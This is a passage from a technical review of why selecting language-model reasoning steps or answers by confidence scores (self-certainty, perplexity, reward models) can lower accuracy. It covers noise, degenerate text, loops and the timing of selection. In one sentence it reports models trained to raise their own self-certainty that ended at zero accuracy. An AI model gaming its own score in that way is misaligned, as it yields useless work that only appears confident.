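With 512 responses per problem, this method averaged 74.6% over four models and four mathematics contests, against 69.2% for majority voting and 72.9% for a version of Fu and colleagues' filter applied to the end of the response. Using only confidence at the end, without subtracting confidence at the start, reduced accuracy to 70.2%. The method therefore penalises a confident start, whereas Legrand and colleagues chose the most confident opening steps. Wang and colleagues studied much longer responses and excluded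 Qwen3 because they expected its training to disturb the pattern.

Their method kept improving as the number of responses grew from 8 to 256, but raising β helped only up to a point. For the DeepSeek model, accuracy peaked at a β of about 10 and then levelled off or fell slightly. They attributed this to relying too much on the change in confidence and ignoring its overall level. The best β differed between models, so they used problems with known answers to set it.

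The quality of the reasoning also needs to be checked for each model. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compared nine open models on six benchmarks, scoring their most confident reasoning for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. Selecting on confidence improved the reasoning in some cases and made it worse in others, and models with similar accuracy could differ widely in reasoning quality.

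## First explanation: picking the maximum of noisy scores

When scores are noisy, choosing the highest one partly selects for luck. Suppose sixteen candidate steps are equally good, and each one's score is its quality plus random noise. The highest-scoring candidate is then the one with the most favourable noise, and its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also affects researchers who compare several treatments and report the result of the most successful one.

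In March 2026, Dalal and colleagues used this bias to explain why a wider beam search can lower accuracy. Their argument applies to any imperfect score, so it might also explain why selecting at every step did worse in the Danish experiment.

"Noise" here means anything that changes the self-certainty score but has no bearing on correctness, such as how many digits a step contains. A model that scores the same text twice gets the same self-certainty both times, so averaging repeated scores doesn't remove this noise.

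### How the winner's bonus grows with the pool

Dalal and colleagues imagine a pool of n candidates, one correct and n − 1 wrong. The correct candidate's quality is higher by Δ than that of the wrong ones. Each candidate's score is its quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

The correct candidate draws its noise once, and on average this adds nothing to its score. The wrong candidates draw n − 1 times, and only the highest of their scores matters. The chance that a normal draw exceeds t standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), so about one of the n − 1 draws will exceed t when (n − 1) · exp(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives the bonus that the best wrong candidate gets from luck:

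bonus ≈ σ · √(2 log(n − 1))

Dalal and colleagues argue that a larger pool stops being useful once this bonus equals the correct candidate's lead, Δ. Setting the two equal gives the limit:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

If the lead equals one standard deviation of the noise (Δ/σ = 1), the limit is about 2.6 candidates. It is 8.4 for Δ/σ = 2 and 91 for Δ/σ = 3. A beam of width k chooses from k² candidates, so these limits allow widths of up to 1, 2 and 9. Because the limit grows quickly with Δ/σ, Dalal and colleagues advise improving the score before widening the search.

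The square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. The highest of seven normal draws averages 1.35σ, while the formula gives 1.97σ. With exact averages, the bonus equals the lead at about 5, 28 and 450 candidates for the same three ratios.

A bigger problem is that, at n̂, picking the highest score is still much better than picking at random. The best wrong candidate's average score has caught up with the correct candidate's, so the correct candidate has roughly an even chance of outscoring all the wrong ones. With Δ/σ = 2 and eight candidates, the correct one has the highest score 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

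Dalal and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that a wrong candidate wins. The bound reaches 100% at n̂, but every probability is at most 100%, so this doesn't show that selection fails there.

### The beam-search experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark covering ten subject areas. They ran beam search with widths from 1 to 4. A width of 1 means sampling a single solution, with no selection. One version of the search scored partial solutions by perplexity, calculated over the question and all the steps so far. The other used a process reward model (PRM) and counted only its score for the latest step. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

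| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity, going from no selection to the widest beam changed accuracy by +0.1 points for Qwen, −5.4 for Llama and −3.9 for Mistral. With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4, with gains of 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points.

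The two declines are uncertain. Llama's is about 1.5 times its combined standard error and Mistral's about 1.2 times, while researchers usually look for a ratio of about 2. The PRM gains are only a little clearer, at 1.9 to 2.1 times. These standard errors include differences in difficulty between subjects, which largely cancel when every width uses the same questions. A paired comparison might therefore have given firmer results in both cases.

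The experiment doesn't test the formula for n̂, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the accuracies that the largest useful width was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. For perplexity, they put n̂ at about 2, which is the lowest value the formula can give and corresponds to Δ = 0. But if perplexity carried no information about correctness, choosing by it would be like choosing at random, and accuracy would stay level, as Qwen's did. A real drop of four or five points would therefore need another cause.

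Dalal and colleagues then looked at individual choices by Mistral in high-school biology, where accuracy was 63.0% without selection and 59.7% at width 4. In one question, the search had 12 candidates at the second level, and a path leading to the wrong answer, C, beat a path leading to the right answer, A, by 0.009 (−3.0405 against −3.0496).

They also collected 25 questions that the model got right without selection and wrong at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had higher scores. In the question above, for example, the wrong solution scored −2.84 and the correct one −6.71. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search that keeps the highest of many scores will usually end with a higher score than a single sample, whether its answer is right or wrong. A fairer test would also include the questions where the beam corrected a mistake.

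Across 2,770 choices in this subject, the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart 44.3% of the time. Dalal and colleagues suggest using such margins as a warning sign, since a system can measure them without knowing the right answers. They also recommend a pilot run that compares width 2 with width 1 on a small set of questions. Small margins suggest that many choices were close to random. But choosing at random between candidates leaves accuracy unchanged, so near-ties can explain why selection fails to help but not why it does harm. Margins also shrink as the number of candidates grows, and the top two may lead to the same answer.

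The experiment measured confidence only with perplexity. Dalal and colleagues left self-certainty to future work but thought it might have a better signal-to-noise ratio. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, correct answers outscored incorrect ones 61.5% of the time. Assuming equal normal noise, a rough estimate from that rate is Δ/σ ≈ 0.4, which gives a limit n̂ of 2.1 candidates. Yet when Kang and colleagues chose the most confident answer on MATH, accuracy was still rising at 64 candidates. The models were different, but the gap between 2 and 64 is large enough to suggest that selection can keep helping beyond n̂.

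### Why equal noise can't push accuracy below the baseline

The winner's curse makes the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate smaller than its measured lead, but not negative. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that scores highest. The expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If that share is a quarter, a candidate that scores 4 points above the average is expected to be about 1 point better.

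A short proof shows the same for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose that candidates are independent and that each has the same chance p of being correct. Correct and incorrect candidates have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and correct ones score higher by Δ on average. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, then for a candidate with score s,

odds of being correct = p/(1 − p) · exp[ (Δ/σ²) · (s − m) ]

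These odds always increase with s. Adding a candidate to the pool changes the selection only if the new candidate scores higher than the current leader, in which case it is also more likely to be correct. Accuracy therefore can't fall as the pool grows. A pool of one is a random pick, so taking the top score can't do worse than picking at random. The formula already accounts for luck, because s includes the noise.

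Dalal and colleagues reach a different conclusion partly because their pool always contains exactly one correct candidate, so every candidate added to it is wrong. In practice, sampling more also produces more correct candidates, and they acknowledge that several correct candidates generally make selection easier. The table gives the percentage chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct under each assumption.

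| Candidates | One correct, random pick | One correct, top score (Δ/σ = 1) | A quarter correct, top score (Δ/σ = 1) | A quarter correct, top score (Δ/σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 55 | 55 | 36 |
| 16 | 6 | 26 | 67 | 41 |
| 64 | 2 | 11 | 78 | 46 |

If only one candidate is correct, accuracy falls as the pool grows, but the accuracy of a random pick falls faster. If a quarter of the candidates are correct, a random pick is right 25% of the time at every pool size, and picking the top score beats that by more as the pool grows. In the last column, which uses the ratio estimated for self-certainty, accuracy rises by only about 5 points each time the pool quadruples. Noise therefore explains inflated scores and slow improvement, but not a decline.

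*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that also covers degrees of quality. If the noise doesn't depend on quality and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal noise, the expected quality of the selected candidate never falls as the pool grows. The paper's simulations with up to 512 candidates showed no decline under normal noise.

They also show that when the noise takes extreme values much more often than a normal distribution would, a very high score is more likely to be a fluke than a sign of quality. The expected quality of the winner eventually falls back towards that of a random pick. Such noise could produce the milder version of the Danish result, in which accuracy fell from its peak but stayed above the level without selection.

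Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive a turning point that looks much like n̂:

n* = exp[ Δ² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ]

Here σ_w and σ_c are the standard deviations of the scores of wrong and correct answers, and accuracy starts to fall only if σ_w is larger. This formula uses the difference between two amounts of noise, where Dalal and colleagues use the noise itself. As the difference shrinks to zero, the turning point goes to infinity. If the noise is equal and correct answers have a higher average score, accuracy approaches 100%.

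The argument also applies when selection is limited to the opening steps, as in the experiment by Legrand and colleagues. A step's quality here is the chance that ordinary generation from that point reaches the right answer. Selecting at the first four steps and selecting at the first five differ only in how the system chooses the fifth step. If a higher score at that step means higher expected quality, selecting there can't lower accuracy, and the same holds for every later step. An inverted U can therefore occur only if, at some steps, the highest-scoring candidate is worse on average than one picked at random.

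The proof depends on correct candidates scoring higher on average. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies beam search that ranks partial answers by the model's own probabilities, which the system estimates from samples. More samples make those estimates more accurate, but that doesn't help if the model actually assigns a higher probability to a wrong opening. The paper constructs a case in which a beam of width 1 discards the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples the system draws.

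### Later tests and the proposed correction

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, tested the prediction that wider search can hurt. They used a small Qwen maths model and a PRM trained on maths problems, and raised both the number of partial solutions and the number of candidates for each from 1 to 8 together. On samples of 100 questions, beam search held up well on MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data, but accuracy began to fall at a setting of about 5 on olympiad problems and about 3 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. They see this as agreeing with Dalal and colleagues.

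In their main results, beam search with five partial solutions and five candidates for each scored 44.8% on ScienceQA, well below the single-sample baseline of 56.0%. The gap is many times larger than the variation between runs, so equal noise can't explain it. The PRM's scores must have been systematically misleading outside maths.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing the final solution by its score. When Fadeeva and colleagues took a majority vote among the finished solutions instead, accuracy on ScienceQA was 62.1%. The search had kept enough good solutions, but the score was a poor way to choose among them.

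They also added normally distributed noise to the PRM's scores. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, and on ScienceQA it fell more for beam search than for their own method, which accepts candidates with a probability that depends on their scores. This confirms that noise makes selection less useful, but it doesn't show that noise alone makes selection worse than not selecting at all.

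Dalal and colleagues also proposed a correction, which neither they nor Fadeeva and colleagues tested. At each choice, the system would estimate σ from the spread of the candidates' scores, calculate the expected bonus and subtract it from the highest score.

The correction seems unlikely to help choose between candidates. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting it only from the top score would often move the runner-up into first place, even though the runner-up is less likely to be correct if the scores are equally noisy. The corrected score could still help decide whether the winner is good enough to replace a default answer.

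An earlier version of the idea did work in video games. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, let trained Atari-playing agents look ahead at the results of possible moves before choosing one. This often lowered their scores, sometimes to the level of random play, because the agents estimated the value of each resulting position less accurately when they had rarely met such positions in training. Hallak and colleagues therefore assumed more noise for moves that the agent would not normally make, and subtracted the resulting extra bonus from those moves only. That can change which move is chosen, and in several games it more than doubled the agents' scores. The 2026 theory instead assumes the same amount of noise for every candidate, so it leaves out the difference in noise that made both the harm and the correction possible.

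## Second explanation: the most confident text is often bad text

The proof for equal noise depends on one property: a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. Once that stops being true, selecting harder can lower accuracy. If a share p of all candidates is correct, then for any kind of noise

odds of being correct at score s = p/(1 − p) · f_c(s) / f_w(s)

where f_c(s) and f_w(s) measure how common the score s is among correct and wrong candidates. Larger pools have higher winning scores, so what matters for them is this ratio at the very highest scores. If the share of correct candidates drops there, accuracy eventually falls from its peak. If the share drops below p, a large enough pool does worse than a random pick.

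Legrand and colleagues suspect a similar problem, in which degenerate paths such as repetition or filler score as confident but make no progress. Such text can do a lot of damage even if it is rare.

### How rare text can win

Suppose that 49% of a model's answers are correct, 49% contain ordinary errors and 2% are degenerate. Degenerate answers always score highest and ordinary errors always score lowest. With n candidates, the chance that none is degenerate is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that all are ordinary errors is 0.49ⁿ. A correct answer wins in the remaining cases:

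accuracy = 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ

| Candidates | Correct answer wins (%) | Ordinary error wins (%) | Degenerate answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 72.4 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| 36 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| 64 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 72.6 |

Accuracy peaks at five candidates. With five, the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer, and each further candidate mainly adds another chance of drawing a degenerate one. With 36 or more candidates, picking one at random would be more accurate than picking the most confident.

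The usual check on a confidence score, which compares random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, would miss this failure among the highest-scoring answers. The correct answer scores higher in 96% of pairs, compared with the 61.5% that Zhou and colleagues measured for self-certainty.

Selecting at every step gives rare degenerate text many more chances to be chosen. If one candidate step in a thousand is degenerate and always scores highest, a system that chooses among 16 candidates at each step will include at least one degenerate step in 4.7% of 3-step solutions and 47% of 40-step solutions. Without selection, 3.9% of 40-step solutions would include one. Selecting only at the first three of 40 steps gives 8.2%, so this simple model reproduces the advantage of stopping selection early.

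The gap is much smaller for shorter solutions. Over eight steps, 12% of solutions contain a degenerate step when selecting throughout, compared with 5% when selecting only at the first three steps. Lowering the assumed rate to one step in 10,000 also reduces the 40-step figure from 47% to 6%. And one degenerate step doesn't have to ruin a solution, since the model may carry on after a line of filler.

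### Unanswered problems

Some bad text does score as highly confident when confidence is measured by perplexity. Kang and colleagues plotted the scores of 64 responses per question on fairly hard MATH problems, separating correct responses, incorrect responses and those that gave no answer. The responses with no answer often repeated themselves, stopped early or ran on too long. Disproportionately many had very low perplexity, so selecting for low perplexity would favour them. This might also explain the four-to-five-point falls that Dalal and colleagues found with wider perplexity-guided beams, if those falls were real.

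Self-certainty did better on this test. Responses without an answer had lower self-certainty than the others. This is direct evidence against the second explanation, at least for whole answers from that model. But Kang and colleagues put repetition, early stopping and overlong reasoning in one group, so their plot doesn't show how repetitive text scores on its own.

The way self-certainty is defined may lead it to reward repetition. Suppose that a model in a loop raises the probability of the next token from 99% to 99.99%, while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Each of their probabilities falls to a hundredth of its former value, which adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the score at that position. The scores of the correct and incorrect answers about the 16 glasses differed by only 0.68. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) confirms that useless text can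 have high self-certainty, since two models trained to raise their self-certainty ended with an accuracy of zero.

### Averages that rest on very little text

Kang and colleagues also report a collapse with self-certainty itself. Besides voting and picking the most confident response, they tried scoring each answer by the total or average self-certainty of the responses that gave it, then choosing the answer with the highest score. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

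| Rule | 8 responses (%) | 64 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| Highest total self-certainty | 59.06 | 63.51 |
| Most confident single response | 54.63 | 56.70 |
| Highest average self-certainty | 46.92 | 32.94 |

Taking the first usable answer gave about 49%, so choosing by average was worse than not selecting, and much worse with the larger pool. But picking the single most confident response from the same pools worked better as the pools grew, so the averaging must be responsible for the decline.

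Kang and colleagues say only that averaging may underrepresent answers that come up often. A likely reason is that rare answers have averages based on one or two responses, which vary much more than an average over dozens. Suppose 40 of 64 responses agree on the correct answer and the other 24 each give a different wrong one. Suppose also that correct responses score 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, roughly the lead estimated earlier for self-certainty. The correct answer's average will then be close to 0.4 standard deviations above the wrong answers' mean, while the highest-scoring wrong answer will be nearly 2 above it, so averaging almost never selects the correct answer. Picking the most confident single response usually does, because any of the 40 correct responses could have the highest score.

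None of the answers in this example are degenerate. Wrong answers get the highest scores because their averages can vary more, and that is enough to meet the condition for a fall.

Step-level selection may have a similar weakness, because it compares averages over steps of different lengths, from 5 to 300 tokens in the experiments by Legrand and colleagues. If the values at different tokens were independent, an average over 5 tokens would have nearly eight times the standard deviation of an average over 300. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real ratio is smaller, but short steps should still be selected disproportionately often. Many of them would be headings or phrases that introduce an equation, and a solution made largely of them could run out of steps.

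Kang and colleagues' finding that self-certainty hardly depends on length doesn't rule this out, because the scores of short texts can vary much more than those of long texts even when the averages are the same.

### Wide beams in machine translation

Machine translation researchers found the same kind of decline years earlier. Their systems usually generate a translation one token at a time by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations at each step, choosing those with the highest total probability. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, shows that quality peaks with a beam of 10 partial translations, then falls as larger beams produce translations that are too short. The survey measures quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

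Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search method that always finds the translation to which the model gives the highest probability. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. Beam search with a beam of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences but scored 30.3 BLEU, while the exact search scored 2.1. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. For three other translation models, it was empty for between 26% and 48% of sentences.

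The empty translation has an advantage because each additional token multiplies a translation's total probability by a number below one. Dividing the log-probability by the length removes most of that advantage. On the half of the test set with shorter running times, this raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, close to the 37.0 that a beam of 10 scored without the correction. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) found no decline in translation or speech recognition quality with beams of up to 800, as long as the search corrected for length.

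Perplexity and self-certainty both include this correction because they are averages per token, so stopping early no longer automatically improves the score. The most famous failure of wide beams is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a system selects reasoning steps on self-certainty.

*Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) describes a pattern that may be more relevant. Across three tasks, widening the beam led the search to select more sequences that began with a very improbable token and continued with highly probable ones. These sequences tended to be worse than less probable sequences that lacked this pattern. When Cohen and Beck barred the search from making such improbable choices, widening the beam no longer made the output worse.

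Self-certainty has no built-in protection against this, because the score at each position doesn't depend on which token the software draws there. All 16 candidates for a step start from the same text, so they have the same self-certainty at their first token, even if one of them starts with a token that had a 1% chance. Perplexity would at least penalise the candidate for that token. An odd opening doesn't lower self-certainty by itself, so the candidate can still be selected if its continuation is predictable.

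### Repetition and the likelihood trap

Correcting for length doesn't prevent repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes. With a beam of 32, the model was soon just repeating the name of a Mexican university. With beams of 64 or more, it stopped immediately after the prompt.

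They also found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. This effect makes loops hard to leave. It also means that degenerate steps may not be independent in step-level selection, although the constructed example assumed they were. Once selection accepts one repetition, further repetitions become more likely and score higher on confidence.

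In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. For one prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' strong start to a season, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon repeated the prompt was far more probable, at −14.

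Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples fell beyond the peak, but a pool of 16 samples would contain at least one up to 8% of the time, and a pool of 64 up to 27%. Best-of-N selection on perplexity can therefore select text from beyond the peak. Zhang and colleagues also built a sampler that favoured probable continuations but rejected any beyond the peak, and raters still judged its output poor compared with that of other methods.

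### Why a good model can have bad favourites

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model could give its highest probability to bad text if its training data contained a little bad text with low variety. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and ten bad outputs sometimes appear in their place. Each good abstract has a tiny probability because there are so many. One of the bad outputs becomes the most probable text once the bad outputs together make up more than about 8 in 10³⁰ of the data. With only 20 good abstracts, the threshold would be a third.

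Some evidence supports this account. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) linked the decline seen with wide beams to noise in the training data, and adding examples whose "translation" merely copied the source made the failures worse. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a much larger model, with 1,000 prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. By contrast, *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) found no decline with wider beams in a task where the output is one inflected word and so has little room to vary.

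A maths problem usually has one right answer but very many ways of writing out the working, so its reasoning steps are closer to the abstracts than to the inflected words. But a system that samples can only choose from the outputs it draws, and picking from n samples makes any kind of output at most n times as likely. The model's most probable output may have a chance of only one in a trillion, and a choice among 16 samples will practically never find it, even over 40 steps. The second explanation works only if degenerate steps turn up about once in a thousand samples, and the results from exact search don't show that they do.

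### Loops in reasoning models

More recent work shows that models trained to write long reasoning produce degenerate text fairly often when software favours their most probable tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several open models on AIME problems. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, and the 32B version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for the larger model whose reasoning it was trained on. More random sampling largely removed the loops.

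Pipis and colleagues explain how a model's most probable action can be one that makes no progress. Suppose 70% of the actions in the training data are steps forward and 30% are returns to the start. Returning to the start is easy to learn. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps forward is right, it splits the 70% evenly among them. Each step then gets 14%, and returning to the start becomes the most probable action. In a small model they trained on such a task, greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, while guessing among the five paths would have succeeded in 20%.

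Something similar happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B tried a real AIME problem about pairs of letters. It began sensibly, then kept re-deriving the same fact about how each pair forms a word. When Pipis and colleagues gave the larger model the text from before the final loop, the larger model made substantial progress. The looping model also became more confident in a loop as the loop continued, as Holtzman and colleagues had seen with GPT-2.

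Choosing steps by self-certainty could favour the same kind of step as greedy decoding, because a restatement of something already in the text is usually easier to predict than a new idea. Kim and Kim provide some support for this. They selected among ten responses per question using self-certainty, perplexity or entropy, then recomputed the scores with the links between steps disrupted. In one test, the model scored each step without access to the earlier ones. Averaged over five benchmarks and the three scores, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.3 for a Llama model and 0.2 for a Phi model, according to their table (the paper's text gives different figures, including a larger drop for Phi). Shuffling the steps had similarly small effects on Qwen and Llama, and raised Phi's accuracy.

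Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mainly measure local fluency. If so, a fluent step that contributes nothing could score as well as a useful one. But the drops would also be small if selecting on confidence had gained little in the first place, and some individual drops were large. Llama, for example, lost 6.8 points on MATH500 without the earlier steps.

Two findings count against loops as the cause of the decline in the Danish experiment. Its models were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and Pipis and colleagues saw little looping in several models of that type. Legrand and colleagues also report that, without selection, incorrect solutions often ran to the maximum length while their self-certainty steadily fell, whereas a model stuck in a loop should become more confident. However, selection might produce failures that ordinary generation doesn't.

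Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested the effect of discouraging repetition by varying the bonus for new words in their step-level search. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 58.9% to 57.5%, a difference of less than half a problem, while doubling it lowered accuracy to 51.9%. Removing it may have had little effect because the rule that halts repetitive solutions caught the worst cases, and because choosing between two candidates is much weaker selection than choosing among 16. In experiments by He and colleagues, beam search guided by the model's own probabilities held up better than best-of-N on hard problems and long solutions. In that beam search, a separate reward model chose among the finished answers, so a few degenerate paths would do little harm as long as a good one survived.

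None of these studies examined steps selected for their self-certainty. The evidence comes from whole answers, other scores or greedy decoding. The constructed example depends on how often candidate steps are degenerate, which has not been measured.

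## Third explanation: early steps decide, and late selection does harm

Noise and degenerate text could mislead selection at any step, but Legrand and colleagues suggest that position also matters. On their account, the first few steps of a solution set the plan, and the later steps mostly carry it out. Selection can change the answer when it picks a better plan, but it changes very little when the options are two ways of writing out the same calculation.

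Liao and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They had reasoning models answer from their first step alone, and when that answer was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. The models recovered less often on harder problems.

### Self-certainty along a solution

In the first of two measurements, Legrand and colleagues sorted the eight ordinary solutions to each problem by whether the answer was correct, then averaged self-certainty at each step. In all five models, correct solutions had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps, with a gap that emerged within about the first 20 steps. Twenty steps isn't very early, since the solutions most likely to be correct had only 5 to 10 steps.

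The comparison also mixes easy and hard problems, so part of the gap may reflect problem difficulty. Selection relies instead on differences between solutions to the same problem.

The second measurement used solutions written with selection. At each step, Legrand and colleagues calculated how far the chosen candidate was ahead of its rivals:

gain = Σᵢ (C* − Cᵢ)

Here C* is the self-certainty of the chosen step and Cᵢ is the self-certainty of each candidate. Four candidates scoring 18.0, 17.5, 17.3 and 17.2 give a gain of 2.0. The gain shrank steadily as the solution progressed. It started at similar levels in correct and incorrect solutions, but after the first few steps it was smaller in the correct ones. Legrand and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a stable plan early in successful solutions but keeps exploring competing ideas in unsuccessful ones.

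A small gain means that the candidates are almost tied on confidence, so there is little difference to select on. Late gains are smallest in the solutions that reach a correct answer, but this can't rule out harm from late selection, because any solution that late selection spoils counts as incorrect, and its gains go into the average for incorrect solutions.

### Early against late confidence

Research on when a reasoning model should stop also provides evidence that early confidence is informative. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on maths and science questions. Whenever a model wrote "Wait", they made it give a final answer and measured its confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Correct solutions reached high confidence early. Confidence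 later rose in incorrect solutions too, so the two groups were easiest to tell apart near the start.

This seems to conflict with Legrand and colleagues' finding that self-certainty steadily fell in incorrect solutions, but the two groups measured different things. A model's confidence in a wrong answer can rise while the text around it remains hesitant.

Hosseini and colleagues built a stopping rule on this pattern. A step is unstable if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55, where cᵢ is confidence at that step. A fall in confidence from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50, so the step is unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.65 gives 0.80, so it is not. Each unstable step adds log(T/Tᵢ) + 1 to a running total, where Tᵢ is the step's position in tokens and T is the current position, so earlier steps add more. At token 10,000, an unstable step at token 1,000 adds 3.3 and one at the current position adds 1. The model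 stops when the total gets too high or when its confidence passes a threshold of 0.90 to 0.95. With Qwen3-4B, the rule cut average reasoning length from 8,344 tokens to 5,865 and lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 76.9%.

Weighting early steps more heavily gave the best trade-off between accuracy and length, equal weights came second, and weighting late steps more heavily did worst. The late-weighting result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula, log(Tᵢ/T) + 1, gives many early steps a negative weight, and over evenly spaced steps the weights add up to almost zero. The weighted total therefore hardly grows as a solution gets longer, even though length is a strong sign of error. Incorrect solutions by Qwen3-4B on AIME averaged over 25,000 tokens, while correct ones averaged about 12,000. Early weighting also beat equal weights, which is a fairer comparison.

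Other studies find the opposite pattern. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) sampled 128 solutions per question from a 1.5B reasoning model, using 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks. They trained a small network to predict whether a solution was correct from its sequence of confidence values alone. When given the values for only 64 consecutive tokens, the network generally predicted better if those tokens were nearer the end of the solution. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) also shows that the confidence curves of correct and incorrect solutions overlap heavily early on.

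These findings are compatible with an advantage for early selection. A solution is easier to judge at the end, because the answer is already there, but by then choosing between steps can change very little. Selecting among early steps may be worthwhile even if they give a weaker signal, because all later steps build on them.

### Looking ahead before choosing

*DeepLook* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects only where confidence drops. The system writes in fixed-length segments and intervenes roughly when the current segment is the least confident of the last eight. It discards that segment, samples 64 replacements and continues each one for several more segments. It then ranks the replacements by the average confidence of these continuations, ignoring each replacement's own confidence. The highest-ranked replacement becomes part of the main solution. The system also completes some of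 the others and takes a majority vote at the end. In the main experiments, it could intervene at most twice per problem.

An 8B model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 when the system looked one segment ahead and 83.3% when it looked 16 ahead, a difference of three problems out of 30. Across 16 combinations of model and contest, the method matched or beat the low-compute version of Fu and colleagues' filter in 12, while using 87.3% fewer tokens. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for the saving in computation is stronger.

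Yang and colleagues also found that uncertainty appeared earlier in incorrect solutions. With Qwen3-32B, incorrect solutions had 11.60 uncertain segments on average and correct ones had 5.68. The first uncertain segment came 24% of the way through incorrect solutions and 41% of the way through correct ones. Length could account for much of this. The trigger compares each segment with its recent neighbours, so it flags some segments in any solution and more in longer ones. If the first flag comes after the same number of segments in both groups, it comes proportionally earlier in the longer solutions. If incorrect solutions were twice as long as correct ones, as Hosseini and colleagues saw on AIME, the differences would be about this size.

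In step-level selection, a difficult step may be uncertain but make the rest of the solution easier. Legrand and colleagues score each candidate step only on its own tokens, so their scores don't include this benefit. Looking ahead to the model's confidence in later steps can account for it, but only when that confidence is a good guide to correctness. On graduate-level science questions, a model that had invented a fact could continue confidently from it. The 8B model scored 64.6% on these questions with lookahead, compared with 71.7% with Fu and colleagues' filter.

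### What a decline would require

As the discussion of noise showed, accuracy can fall at later steps only if the most confident candidate there is worse on average than a random one. If late selection were no better than choosing at random, accuracy would rise over the first few steps and then level off.

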